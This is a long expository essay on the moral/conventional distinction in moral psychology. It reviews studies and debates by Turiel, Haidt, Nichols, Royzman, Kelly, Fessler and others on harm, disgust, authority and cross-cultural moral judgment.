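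A harder problem is that Haidt didn't ask about authority. Suppose a woman in Recife thinks that eating a pet dog is bad in every country, but only because God forbids it. Haidt would classify her judgment as moral. Turiel would also ask her whether the act would be fine if God allowed it, and she might say that it would.

Stich concludes that Haidt and Turiel were arguing about different things. Turiel's definition describes the judgments that his own test classifies as moral, so a different test cannot refute it. Strictly speaking this is right, but it understates the problem Haidt's findings pose for Turiel. Haidt asked one question much like Turiel's, and many people said that acts they considered harmless were wrong in other countries too. Defenders of the definition have to suppose that a large share of those people would have changed their minds if an authority had permitted the acts.

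### Why did class matter so much?

Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin proposed in 2014 that the class difference might reflect how well people reason rather than what they value. They started from Turiel's distinction between intrinsic harm, which an act does whatever the local rules and expectations are, and harm that an act does only because of those rules. Torturing a puppy hurts it even where everybody approves. Driving on the left is dangerous in the United States, but it would be safe if everyone there did it.

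To tell the two kinds of harm apart, people have to set aside the rules they live by and imagine different ones. Royzman and his colleagues thought that some people are better at this, or more willing to try. They measured it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three math puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In their main study, 572 Americans took the test online after judging several stories. When judging, they had to imagine a country where everyone had come together and decided that the act in the story was OK, and say whether it would still be wrong for someone raised there.

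In that imagined country, 84 percent said it would still be wrong to sell counterfeit concert tickets, 64 percent said so about a brother and sister kissing passionately, and 20 percent said so about wearing pajamas to the office. People with low scores on the puzzles were more likely to condemn the kissing and the pajamas. Scores made no difference to answers about the tickets. The researchers had predicted this because fraud does intrinsic harm. Other research has linked poverty to weaker cognitive performance, so they suggested that Haidt's poorer participants moralized more because of "cognitive limitations".

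But Royzman and his colleagues, who measured reflection, did not compare social classes. Haidt had compared them, but he had no measure of reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Royzman's team could have tested the idea directly by collecting data from both groups.

There are also reasons to doubt that it would pass. The correlation between puzzle scores and condemning the siblings was only −0.17. By a rough calculation, people who scored one standard deviation higher were about 8 percentage points less likely to condemn them. In Philadelphia, 80 percent of Haidt's poorer adults thought a custom of siblings kissing was bad, compared with 17 percent of the students. A three-puzzle test is crude, and a better one might show a stronger relationship, but the relationship would have to be much stronger to account for that 63-point gap. In a second sample of 126 people,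 years of schooling did not predict answers about the siblings.

Haidt's comparison stories also count against the idea. If poorer adults in Philadelphia had trouble imagining different rules, they should have said that going to school without a uniform was bad everywhere. Only 10 percent did, almost the same share as among the students, so they could imagine other rules about clothes. Royzman and his colleagues might answer that imagining other rules is harder when an act disgusts people. They could be right, but their study does not show it.

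### Incest in Turiel's own results

Two years before Haidt's study appeared, Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb published a monograph on difficult cases. They asked American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, with killing and rape for comparison. They looked for mentions of harm in the students' reasons rather than asking directly whether the acts harmed anyone. Many of the students who thought abortion was wrong mentioned harm to the unborn child, and many also thought pornography was harmful. These answers fit Turiel's definition, as beliefs about souls do.

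A substantial number of students said that incest was wrong, that it was also wrong in other countries, and that its wrongness did not depend on laws or common practice. These answers meet all of Turiel's criteria for a moral judgment. Yet the students typically justified them by appealing to psychological normality, to a biological or religious order, or to custom and tradition, and usually did not mention harm, justice or rights.

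Royzman and his colleagues read the same monograph differently. They conclude that people treat incest more like a convention, because 53 percent of the students thought it should be legal in the United States and 68 percent thought it should be legal in another country. But someone can think an act is wrong everywhere without wanting a law against it. The definition is also supposed to cover every judgment that shows the moral pattern, so even a sizable minority who showed that pattern without seeing harm would be a problem for it.

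Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb recognized that these answers would count as moral by the criterion judgments, but they reserved the word "moral" for "prototypical" judgments, which concern harm, fairness or rights where no strong competing concern is present. This protects the definition by making it true by choice, although Turiel had said ten years earlier that the meaning of "morality" was something to discover. The second prediction can no longer fail if researchers set aside every judgment that shows the moral pattern without perceived harm.

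### Mongolia and China

Two later studies combined Haidt's direct question about harm with questions much closer to Turiel's. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) gave 266 university students in Ulan Bator, Mongolia, two written stories each. Students who thought an act was wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if "an authority that you trust and respect" said it was not, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone thought it was fine. The researchers also asked whether the act hurt anyone, physically or psychologically, and whether it was unfair to anyone.

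Some stories were familiar ones about hitting or stealing. Others resembled Haidt's and involved cleaning a toilet with the national flag, defecating in a Buddhist temple and eating a pet dog that a car had run over. The table shows how many students gave the full moral pattern.

| Act | Students asked | Said it was wrong | Gave the full moral pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting | 43 | 41 | 34 |
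| Stealing | 51 | 48 | 35 |
| Misusing the flag | 42 | 40 | 34 |
| Defiling the temple | 47 | 35 | 29 |
| Eating the dog | 47 | 37 | 25 |
| Eating with one's hands | 41 | 27 | 18 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that students in this study, and in a later one in China, gave the moral pattern for many acts that they called harmless. Stich takes this to show that Haidt was right after all. It is the best evidence so far against Turiel's definition, because researchers did not have to guess whether participants saw harm, and the results can't be dismissed on the grounds that the questions were about punishment.

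The Mongolian results only partly support Haidt. About two-thirds of the students who thought eating the dog was wrong gave the moral pattern, as did about two-thirds of those who thought eating with one's hands was wrong. Either table manners are a moral matter in Ulan Bator, or these questions do not separate morality from convention there as neatly as they do in American preschools. Berniūnas and colleagues found that stories about harm and unfairness drew the moral pattern significantly more often than the conventional stories did, but stories about purity, authority and loyalty did not.

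Many students also saw unfairness in stories of every kind. Turiel's definition includes injustice, so an act that someone considers harmless but unfair still fits it. Some of the apparent exceptions may therefore not be exceptions. The researchers concluded, however, that fairness probably does not explain every case.

In China, morality and manners seem to be even less distinct. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) describe earlier research on *bu daode*, the usual Chinese translation of "immoral". Chinese participants were more likely to apply it to spitting in the street than to killing people. They associated the term with uncultured behavior, and did not necessarily think spitting was worse. In a further study, Chinese participants listed very similar acts as immoral and as uncultured, while Americans' two lists differed markedly.

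For this reason the researchers avoided the word "moral" in their study of 566 students in Shenyang, in northeast China. They asked whether an act would still be wrong if the students' society and people they respected did not think so, and if everyone in another country thought it was fine. The students tended to say yes about harmful and unfair acts, but also about uncultured behavior and failures to show reverence for one's parents. How uncultured an act seemed best predicted these answers, although perceived harm and unfairness also predicted them.

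The contrast with Western countries is sometimes small. *Moralization East and West* compared Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants using Turiel's two main criteria. The Chinese participants moralized only slightly more than the others in the areas that Haidt's later work treats as moral: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

The participants in Ulan Bator and Shenyang were university students, like the people who moralized least in Haidt's three cities. Haidt and colleagues had warned that studies of students would make moral judgment look more uniform across countries than it is. Many students in Ulan Bator and Shenyang still gave the moral pattern for acts well outside harm, justice and rights, so a university education does not by itself confine people's morality to those three.

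## Is it reasoning, emotion or perceived harm that sets moral rules apart?

We can know which acts people treat as moral matters without knowing how they come to treat them that way. Turiel was a constructivist, who thought children work out moral rules for themselves by thinking about what they experience. In a 1983 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines in detail, he imagined a child at nursery school who pushes another child off a swing to get a turn, and hits him. Turiel thought an onlooker could see that this was wrong even if nobody had ever said so and the onlooker knew of no rule against it.

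### From a victim's pain to a rule

The onlooker notices that the victim is in pain and knows from their own experience that being hurt is unpleasant. They also consider why the first child hit the victim and whether that was a valid reason. If the child hadn't done it, the victim would be unhurt, and the onlooker judges that this would have been better. From this they infer that people ought not to hit each other.

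Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011), in *When sentimental rules collide*, describe the comparison as a test that a child could apply to any broken rule by imagining that the act hadn't happened and asking whether other people would have been better off. Someone who was pushed would have been spared pain, but nobody would have benefited if a child hadn't worn pajamas. This explains the moral pattern of answers quite well, since a teacher's permission removes the only reason against wearing pajamas but not the reason against pushing.

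The problem is the last step, from "more desirable" to "ought not". It would have been more desirable for the school picnic to stay dry, but nobody did wrong when it rained. A person can also cause a bad outcome without doing wrong. A nurse who vaccinates a child causes him pain he would not otherwise have felt, but the nurse does nothing wrong. Turiel could reply that the onlooker also considers motives, and that the nurse has a valid reason while the child who wants the swing does not. But an onlooker who can tell which reasons justify hurting someone already knows a good deal about morality, and Turiel does not explain how they learned it.

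The Encyclopedia points out that if the inference is deductive, it needs a further premise. That premise might be the child's belief that people ought not to make others worse off without a valid reason, but then the origin of that belief needs explaining. If the inference is of some other kind, Turiel doesn't say what kind, or how young children come to be able to make it.

It may also seem unlikely that a three-year-old goes through all these steps. May (2018) replies in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that reasoning can be fast and unconscious. A parent may suddenly conclude that their son is on drugs, without having consciously put the evidence together. Children could reason about harm in the same way, though an unconscious inference still needs its premises.

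### Rules with feelings behind them

The philosopher Shaun Nichols's account in *Norms with feeling* (2002) avoids this gap because the "ought not" comes from other people. Parents and others teach children a growing body of rules about what is forbidden, including rules against hitting and against wearing pajamas to school. Children treat hitting differently from wearing pajamas because the thought of a victim's suffering upsets them.

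Nichols argues that people give the moral pattern of answers about an act when it breaks a rule they have learned and is also the kind of act that arouses strong feeling. Strong feeling isn't enough alone, since an earthquake causes terrible suffering without breaking any rule. Nor is a broken rule, since wearing pajamas to school upsets hardly anyone.

Disgusting acts can arouse strong feeling, as suffering does, so Nichols predicted that people would also give something like the moral pattern for forbidden, disgusting acts, even if the acts harm nobody. Turiel would not have predicted this. In Nichols's first experiment, participants judged typical moral and conventional transgressions along with several disgusting ones. In one story, a man at a dinner party spits in his water glass before drinking from it. Nichols asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said that anyone at their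 table could spit in their food or drink.

Participants treated the disgusting acts much more like hitting than like wearing pajamas to school. But they explained that the acts were disgusting, rather than giving the usual moral reasons, such as that the acts hurt someone.

In the second experiment, participants judged the stories and then filled in a questionnaire on how easily they feel disgust. High scorers rated the disgusting transgressions as more serious, while low scorers were more likely to say that the act was wrong only if the hosts had not allowed it. Nichols expected this, since people who feel little disgust at the spitting should see it as only a breach of etiquette.

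If Nichols is right, the moral/conventional task separates rules backed by feelings from other rules, and does not pick out a specifically moral kind of judgment. It would put spitting in a glass in the same class as assault. A defender of Turiel could reply that rules about disgusting behavior form a third domain, neither moral nor merely conventional. The reasons Nichols's participants gave partly support this reply, but their criterion judgments do not distinguish such a domain from the moral one.

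The second experiment is also weaker evidence for a link with disgust than it appears. Nichols measured how easily people felt disgust but did not try to change how disgusted they felt. In four studies, Landy and Piazza found that disgust sensitivity also predicts how people evaluate conventional violations, imprudent acts, other people's competence and aesthetic matters. People who disgust easily may be harsher judges in general. This could explain why they thought Bill's behavior was more serious, and perhaps why they were less willing to let the hosts excuse it.

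### Did Bill hurt the other guests?

Nichols did not ask his participants whether Bill had harmed anyone, although Haidt had used harmless taboo stories nine years earlier to show why researchers should ask. In 2009 Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 percent of their participants thought it had negatively affected other guests at the table. These participants were more likely to say the spitting would be wrong even with the host's permission.

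Royzman, Leeman and Baron also suspected that Nichols had given out the disgust questionnaire at the wrong time. Someone who has just condemned a man for spitting in his glass may describe themselves as more squeamish than they otherwise would. In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants the questionnaire two weeks before the stories. They then asked whether the act would still be wrong if there were no social norm against it, or in a country where people thought it was OK. They call a judgment "socially transcendent" if it does not change under these conditions.

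Participants' ratings of harm predicted which of them made socially transcendent judgments, but their disgust sensitivity did not. The 2009 study also covered incest between siblings, as Royzman and colleagues note in their 2011 paper. For both acts, harm, broadly understood, best predicted whether students moralized them.

These results shift the explanation back toward Turiel's. Nichols needed a case with strong feeling and no victim, but most people in the later study thought the spitting had victims. That may be why they treated it like hitting.

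The other guests presumably suffered disgust, so emotion still plays a part, but it is the guests' emotion rather than the participant's. A participant who doesn't mind the spitting may still know that it will ruin dinner for everyone else. The 2009 results suggest that this knowledge matters more than the participant's own disgust.

The guests' discomfort might also disappear if the norms about spitting changed, so it is not clearly an intrinsic harm, like being pushed off a swing. Someone who thinks Bill's behavior would be wrong even where everyone accepts spitting must either assume that it would still upset people there or have some other objection. We can't tell which from answers to the question about who was "negatively affected".

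### Which comes first, the harm or the anger?

Moral judgment could also lead people to perceive harm, rather than the reverse. People who are already angry about an act may look for a victim to justify their anger. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla tested this in three experiments about broken taboos. Even when told that an act was harmless and involved nobody else, participants presumed that it harmed others. Anger predicted this presumption, but disgust did not.

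In two of the experiments, some participants also had to do a mentally demanding task. These participants were just as angry, but they did not presume that the act did symbolic harm. If the thought of harm had caused their anger, they should have been less angry. The researchers conclude that people presume such harm afterward, as a justification. This is a serious problem for inferring from a correlation that perceived harm makes people moralize an act. The objection applies less well to hitting, which has an actual victim.

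Better evidence for Turiel would come from changing people's beliefs about harm and seeing whether their moral judgments change. Madden came close to this in field work from 1992, which Royzman and colleagues describe. He asked Hindu priests to suppose that the deeds of the living do not affect the souls of the dead, and those willing to suppose this tended to say that the forbidden acts were no longer wrong. This also helps with the difficulty about the widow who eats fish, since the believers themselves, not the researchers, connected the prohibition with harm. However, the priests who refused to suppose this may have had other reasons for the rules.

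Feelings are harder to manipulate separately from beliefs. May explains that anger at a thief includes the thought that the thief had no right to take the wallet, so an experimenter who makes people angry about a theft has also changed what they believe. Many researchers have therefore used disgust unrelated to the act. If this disgust makes people judge embezzlement more harshly, for example, feeling alone has influenced a moral judgment.

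*Moral judgment as information processing* describes a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies in which induced disgust made moral judgments harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). The effect disappeared once the analysts corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. This is evidence against the idea that any bad feeling can turn an act into a moral wrong. It is weaker evidence against Nichols's view, which concerned feelings that the forbidden act itself arouses and held that they worked only in combination with a rule.

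Royzman and colleagues therefore wrote dilemmas to set two such feelings against each other. In each, someone can save a sibling from a terrible fate only by breaking the taboo on incest. Sympathy supports the duty to help a sibling, and disgust supports the taboo. They reasoned that if Nichols is right, people should favor the rule backed by the stronger feeling, so those who are easily disgusted and feel little sympathy should favor keeping the taboo.

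Across three studies, participants' views of how bad the consequences of each option were relative to the other predicted their answers better than their feelings about the dilemmas or their general tendency to feel disgust or sympathy. This supports the idea that adults weigh consequences when moral rules conflict. But Nichols was explaining why people treat a rule as moral in the first place, and his explanation is compatible with people using reasoning to decide between two such rules. Royzman and his colleagues acknowledge that Nichols's account does not directly address dilemmas and that they derived the prediction themselves.

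May finds no compelling evidence that feelings are necessary or sufficient for treating a rule as moral. He allows that feelings may be needed for normal moral development. Turiel's and Nichols's accounts are both partly about development, but the studies of disgust and dilemmas are nearly all about adults.

### Measuring children's pupils

Pupils widen when people are emotionally aroused, so researchers can look for signs of feeling in children too young to describe it. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) showed videos to 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 undergraduates while an eye tracker recorded their pupils.

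Each video showed two women drawing pictures or making clay sculptures. In the moral version, a narrator explained that each woman owned her picture and that only she could destroy it. One woman then began to tear up the other's picture. In the conventional version, nobody owned the pictures, and the rule of the game was to tear them with a ruler, but the woman used her hands. The final scene was the same in both versions. The actors stayed neutral throughout, so viewers could not pick up any emotion from them.

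Participants' pupils widened by 0.10 millimeters on average at the moral transgression and by 0.01 at the conventional one. This difference did not vary significantly with age. Participants also looked at the other woman slightly more when she was a victim (17 percent of the time) than when she was a bystander (15 percent). Those who looked at her longer tended to have pupils that widened more, though the correlation was weak (0.19).

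There are several reasons for caution. The researchers had planned to compare pupils at the same moment in both videos. They later realized that the moral transgression began when the woman touched the other person's picture, and the conventional one 12 seconds later, when she started to tear a picture by hand, so they compared different moments. They found no difference in slower changes in arousal after the transgressions. They also did not check whether the children understood the rule about the ruler, and a child who didn't would have seen no transgression in the conventional video. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as emotion, and their size doesn't show which emotion a person feels.

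If the difference is real, it fits both Turiel's view and Nichols's. Later versions of Turiel's social domain theory give feelings a role, since children learn what harm is partly by being hurt and by empathizing with others who are. On this view, the children were aroused because they understood that the woman was losing something of hers. On Nichols's view, the arousal is what makes them treat the rule against destroying her picture as more than a convention. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that children first draw the distinction without any feeling and become emotional about it only later.

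The last scene was identical in both videos, so the children could have reacted differently only if they remembered whose picture it was or what the rule was. Some understanding therefore came before the feeling. Nichols can accept this, since people have to understand what is happening before it can upset them. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to know whether children's arousal affects their judgments about whether an act would still be wrong if it were allowed or done somewhere else. Yucel and colleagues did not ask the children either question.

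### Is the distinction innate?

Royzman, Leeman and Baron agreed with Turiel about harm but not about where the distinction comes from. They suggested that humans have evolved something like the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids robots to harm humans, even on a human's orders. Children would still learn particular rules from other people. But if a learned rule concerned how one's acts affect others, an innate "proto-prohibition" would automatically give it a special status that doesn't depend on rules or authorities.

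This fills the gap in Turiel's account by treating the step from "it hurts him" to "one ought not to do it" as part of human nature. But it doesn't easily explain why students in Ulan Bator gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they considered harmless, unless some other process can produce the same answers.

Susan Dwyer had already proposed a broader kind of innateness in 1999, in the paper that introduced many philosophers to Turiel's work. She drew on Noam Chomsky's argument that children learn to speak so quickly, and from such limited evidence, because they are born with a universal grammar that restricts what a human language can be like. Dwyer argued that children similarly have "something akin to a Universal Moral Grammar", which would explain why the moral–conventional distinction appears so early and, as she believed, in every culture.

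John Mikhail developed the comparison with grammar further. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail argues that they judge moral cases similarly, using unconscious rules about, for example, whether someone intended a harm or merely foresaw it. He too has used the findings about young children to argue that important parts of morality are innate.

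But an ability can appear early and everywhere because children everywhere have an early chance to learn it. Small children all know that fire is hot, and nobody thinks this knowledge must be innate. The argument from language also depends on the claim that children receive too little evidence to learn the distinction. Jesse Prinz denies this, arguing that caregivers respond differently to moral and conventional misbehavior and so teach the difference even if they never state it.

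Studies that Yucel and colleagues review support Prinz on this point. When parents enforce moral rules, they intervene physically more often, talk more about harm and direct more attention to the victim. Mothers sound angrier about moral transgressions than about other kinds, and infants come to associate a firm tone with moral transgressions in particular. In Nucci and Turiel's preschools, adults reacted about as strongly to conventional transgressions as to moral ones, but a child could still learn from what the adults talked about.

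Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon also question the nativist argument. They accept that humans may have evolved a general ability to learn and follow norms, but they doubt that the evidence shows a specifically moral ability. A child with the general ability could learn from other people which norms depend on authority.

Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) propose that children can also learn that something is wrong through what adults tell them. They argue that seeing harm cannot always be necessary, since people condemn many acts with no obvious effect on anyone's welfare. Yucel and colleagues report that, by age seven, children judge unfamiliar acts to be more wrong when adults describe them in emotional terms. This resembles the combination of teaching and feeling that Nichols described. But a child who thinks an act is very wrong may still think a teacher could permit it.

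## Do the marks of a moral rule stay together outside the schoolyard?

A child who says that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission will usually say that it is also wrong at other schools, and that it is wrong because it hurts. But someone could think, without contradiction, that no teacher can make hitting acceptable and that it is acceptable in another country. If the answers do go together, that is an empirical fact about how people think, and researchers rely on it when they call a judgment moral based on one or two answers.

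According to Kelly and colleagues, most researchers in Turiel's tradition would claim to have discovered two patterns of judgment, each a "nomological cluster" whose parts have a lawlike tendency to occur together. In the moral pattern, people make the criterion judgments about authority, place and time, consider the act fairly serious, and explain its wrongness by harm, injustice or rights. The conventional pattern has none of these marks. The claim that the parts of each pattern cluster is separate from Turiel's claim about which transgressions evoke the moral pattern.

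A tendency can survive some exceptions, so it matters how common they are and whether they have anything in common. The marks could come apart in several ways:

- An act may seem wrong whatever any authority says, but only for some people or in some places. Nucci and Turiel's Orthodox Jewish children thought this about some religious rules, and Nichols's college students thought it about disgusting table manners.
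- An act may seem wrong everywhere, but only until the right authority permits it. A believer might think this about anything God has forbidden to all humanity.
- An act may have most or all of the other marks without harming anyone. In a 1987 study by Nisan, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the moral pattern for mixed-sex bathing and for calling a teacher by his first name.
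- An act may seem harmful and wrong here and now, but acceptable with permission, or in another country or century.

Kelly and colleagues could find no study in which people made that kind of exception for a harmful act. They suspected this was because researchers had used only schoolyard stories, even with adults in prison. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Gilbert Harman had given reasons to think that people might not apply rules against slavery or corporal punishment to distant societies. And in public arguments about detainees at Guantanamo Bay, many people seemed to think that official approval made harsh treatment acceptable.

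### Whipping sailors and bruising commandos

Kelly and colleagues posted a "Four Minute Morality Survey" online and collected complete answers from 1,635 unpaid adults. Their average age was 28, and about 16 percent lived outside the United States. Each person read one story, said whether the act was OK, and rated it from 0 ("not at all bad") to 9 ("very bad"). A second screen changed the story's time or place, or what an authority had said, and repeated both questions. The survey had nine pairs of stories, and about half of the participants saw each pair in reverse order.

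In one pair of stories, Mr. Williams, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago, finds that a sailor who should have been on watch is drunk, and whips him five times. Mr. Adams does much the same on an American cargo ship in 2004. *On the Morality of Harm*, a later reply to critics by Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009), reports that about 90 percent of participants said the modern whipping was not OK, but about half said the old one was OK.

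The stories differ in more than their dates. The one about Mr. Williams adds that no law forbade whipping and that almost everyone thought it appropriate, so participants may have been responding to the rules of the time. They may also have excused him for doing what everyone around him did, without thinking that whipping was right. Participants could answer yes to "Is it OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor?" for either of these reasons, or because they thought whipping was right.

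The result for slavery was much weaker. Eleven percent said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 percent said so about the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic too, but the great majority condemned slavery in both places.

In six pairs, the two versions differed in what an authority had said. In one pair, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal either forbid spanking or allow it. In another, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses elite commandos during mock interrogations, either against the Pentagon's orders or with his superiors' approval. The abuse often leaves bruises or injuries that last a week or more. The table shows the percentage of people who said each act was OK.

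| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping a sailor | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

Everyone judged both versions of a story, so the gap between the columns is the minimum share of people who changed their answer. For the commandos, that minimum is 49 percent. The order of the two screens also affected answers in most of the pairs, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this.

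The ninth pair, about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, tested Nichols's idea that strong feeling makes people treat a rule as general. Seventy-four percent of participants said the practice was OK in foreign cultures, and 56 percent said it was OK for a group in Northern California. Some participants therefore condemned it at home but not abroad. However, Kelly and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the thought of it upset participants.

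Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, points out that two of the survey's transgressions were of the schoolyard kind and produced results similar to the rest. More than half of the adults surveyed said that hitting was OK when nobody had prohibited it, which is very far from what preschoolers say. Something other than whether the misdeeds are children's or adults' must account for this difference.

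In the authority stories, the teacher who spanks the boy when the law forbids it is also knowingly disobeying the law. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking might still say "not OK" because she broke the law, and would change their answer if the law allowed it. Stich and colleagues say this was partly deliberate. They were testing the claim that *any* act people consider both harmful and a transgression will evoke the moral pattern, so they wanted some acts that people might condemn for reasons unrelated to harm.

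Understood that way, the claim was never very plausible. A dentist who drills teeth without a license causes pain and does something wrong, but nobody would be surprised if people said a license would make it all right. A more reasonable version would say that people's answers fit the moral pattern when they think the act is wrong because of the harm. Kelly and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so their results do not test this version. They also did not ask anyone about both permission and distance, so they found that judgments about harmful acts can lack one mark or the other, but could not measure how often the same person's answers lack both.

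The philosopher Ben Fraser objected in 2012 that the experiment had confounds, meaning it varied other things along with the ones under test. *Confounds in moral/conventional studies* (2014) replies that the result held up in a later study without those confounds.

### Did permission make the act less unjust?

Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, repeated part of the survey and considered how people explained their answers. They proposed that harmful acts evoke the moral pattern when people see them as unjust or as violating someone's rights. Many people think that hurting someone is justified as punishment or military training, so the proposal gives no reason to expect the moral pattern from them in those cases.

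Permission can also change whether an act is unjust. Suppose a soldier volunteers for a commando course that everyone knows includes rough interrogations. He has more or less agreed to them, as a boxer agrees to be punched. If the Pentagon has banned the abuse, he has not agreed to it, and a sergeant who beats him wrongs him. A participant could therefore say that the abuse is OK when the Pentagon allows it but not when it is banned, and still believe that nobody can authorize an injustice.

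Sousa and colleagues also objected that group percentages don't show what each person thought. They sorted participants by their pairs of answers and counted those who said an act was not OK in the nearby or forbidden version but OK in the distant or permitted one. In Kelly and colleagues' data, 41 percent did this for the whipping 300 years ago, compared with only 16 percent in the new study. The figure fell from 17.5 percent to 3 percent for whipping with permission, and from 5 percent to zero for slavery. The two studies had identical figures for the commandos and nearly identical ones for the prisoner.

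Stich and colleagues suggest that the new samples, only a fifth to a sixth the size of the old ones, may have been too small. This does not explain the largest difference very well. If 41 percent of people really excused the old whipping, a sample of around 35 would very rarely produce a figure as low as 16 percent. Perhaps having to explain themselves made people more consistent.

Stich and colleagues also reply that they claimed only that harmful transgressions do not reliably evoke the moral pattern, not that most adults fail to treat harm as a moral matter. They think the new data support their claim. They also object that many rights are local, so that taking one away is wrong only where it exists. In New Zealand, but not in India, a 15-year-old who passed the test had the right to a driver's license, and New Zealand's parliament could have raised the age.

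Sousa and colleagues might mean only universal and inalienable rights, such as those in the United Nations' declaration of 1948. But then, according to Stich and colleagues, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that people are rational. An inalienable right is one that no authority can remove, and a universal right is one that everyone has everywhere. Anyone who believes that an act violates such a right, and can draw a simple conclusion, will therefore give the moral pattern. This would be just as true of a harmless act, so harm would not explain the pattern.

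This is a good objection to the wording of the hypothesis, but it leaves open whether people who think a beating is unjust usually see the victim's right as universal or as something more like a driver's license. Logic alone does not answer that, and the answer could differ from one society to another.

No result could count against the appeal to injustice if researchers assume that anyone who changes their answer must have changed their mind about the injustice. Turiel's reply to Shweder had the same weakness. Measuring perceived injustice directly would avoid this problem.

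In *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, Kürthy and Sousa (2024) tested whether injustice affects people's judgments of harmful acts. They gave each of 888 Americans one of four stories about someone who knowingly hurts another person, in either a just or an unjust version. In two of the unjust versions, a boxer hurts an opponent with an illegal punch, and a successful businessman drops two hard-working employees to make slightly more money. In all four stories, more people called the act morally wrong when it was unjust. The effect was very large for the boxer and modest for the businessman. Perceived injustice therefore helps to determine whether people think a harmful act is wrong. But Kürthy and Sousa did not ask whether an unjust punch would be all right with permission, or in another country, so they did not test whether injustice also produces the other marks of a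 moral rule.

### Rape and wife beating in seven societies

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett, Kanovsky and colleagues (2015) asked about acts much harder to defend than a spanking. Their seven short stories included theft, rape and a man beating his wife without provocation. The participants were Tsimane in Bolivia, Shuar in Ecuador, Karo Batak in Indonesia, Sursurunga in Papua New Guinea, villagers from Yasawa in Fiji and Storozhnitsa in Ukraine, and Californians.

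The researchers were testing an idea they call moral parochialism. Condemning a wrong benefits people mainly in their own community, where it improves their reputation and protects them from punishment for tolerating wrongdoers. They gain much less from condemning a stranger who lived long ago, and condemning what a local leader has approved may harm them. If moral judgment evolved for these benefits, people should condemn an act less when it is distant or when an authority accepts it.

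Participants rated how bad an act was by pointing to one of five answers, from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They rated it again supposing that an important person had approved it, or that it had happened long ago or far away. The average judgment became milder in all seven societies.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalyzed these answers by counting how many responses changed. The table restates their results. The first number is the percentage of responses that became milder, and the second is the percentage that went from "bad" or "extremely bad" to neutral or good.

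| Society | Authority approved | Long ago | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane | 31 / 12 | 41 / 23 | 33 / 16 |
| Shuar | 20 / 6 | 22 / 8 | 25 / 8 |
| Karo Batak | 30 / 4 | 33 / 9 | 37 / 9 |
| Storozhnitsa | 31 / 2 | 44 / 11 | 43 / 12 |
| Sursurunga | 17 / 4 | 19 / 3 | 18 / 2 |
| Yasawa | 25 / 13 | 25 / 14 | 27 / 17 |
| California | 19 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 20 / 11 |

Piazza and Sousa conclude that most people everywhere treat unjust harm as wrong regardless of authority, time or place. They also doubt that the difference between "extremely bad" and "bad" means much. Among responses that stayed on the bad side of the scale, 16 percent moved from "extremely bad" to "bad", but 10 percent moved the other way.

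### Less bad, or no longer wrong?

In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) reply that their hypothesis never required anyone to stop condemning an act. It predicts that "remote events should simply trouble actors less than immediate events". A woman may be less disturbed by a murder in 1350 than by one on her street last week, and rate it less bad, while being equally sure that nobody should have committed either.

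The two kinds of change, judging an act less bad and no longer condemning it, do not vary together. When an authority approved of the act, 31 percent of responses in Storozhnitsa became milder but only 2 percent gave up condemnation, compared with 19 percent and 14 percent in California. The Ukrainian villagers therefore look more willing to defer to authority when judged by average badness, but the Californians look more willing by Turiel's criterion of whether the act would still be wrong.

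When Fessler and colleagues repeated their analysis using only two categories, bad and not bad, it still supported parochialism for the seven societies together and for six of them separately. Both sides can be right about the same data, because few people stop condemning these acts, but those who do are not just answering at random.

Fessler and colleagues offer further evidence that judgments shifted mainly toward leniency. Averaged across societies, people who became milder outnumbered those who became harsher by more than 4 to 1 when an authority approved, more than 9 to 1 for acts long ago and more than 11 to 1 for acts far away. These ratios are hard to reconcile with Piazza and Sousa's 16 and 10 percent. Piazza and Sousa left out people who stopped condemning the act altogether, but including them gives, by a rough calculation, only about three milder responses for each harsher one.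 The two teams may have averaged differently. Also, anyone who started at "extremely bad" could only move toward leniency, so even careless answers would tend to make judgments look milder.

Fessler and colleagues think their method probably underestimates parochialism, because the stories were brief and hypothetical, the scale had only two grades of badness, and participants risked nothing by condemning a stranger. The researchers compare the stories to rubber snakes. If a quarter of people around the world were afraid of rubber snakes but not of frayed electrical cords, it would be reasonable to infer an evolved fear of snakes, even though most people were not afraid.

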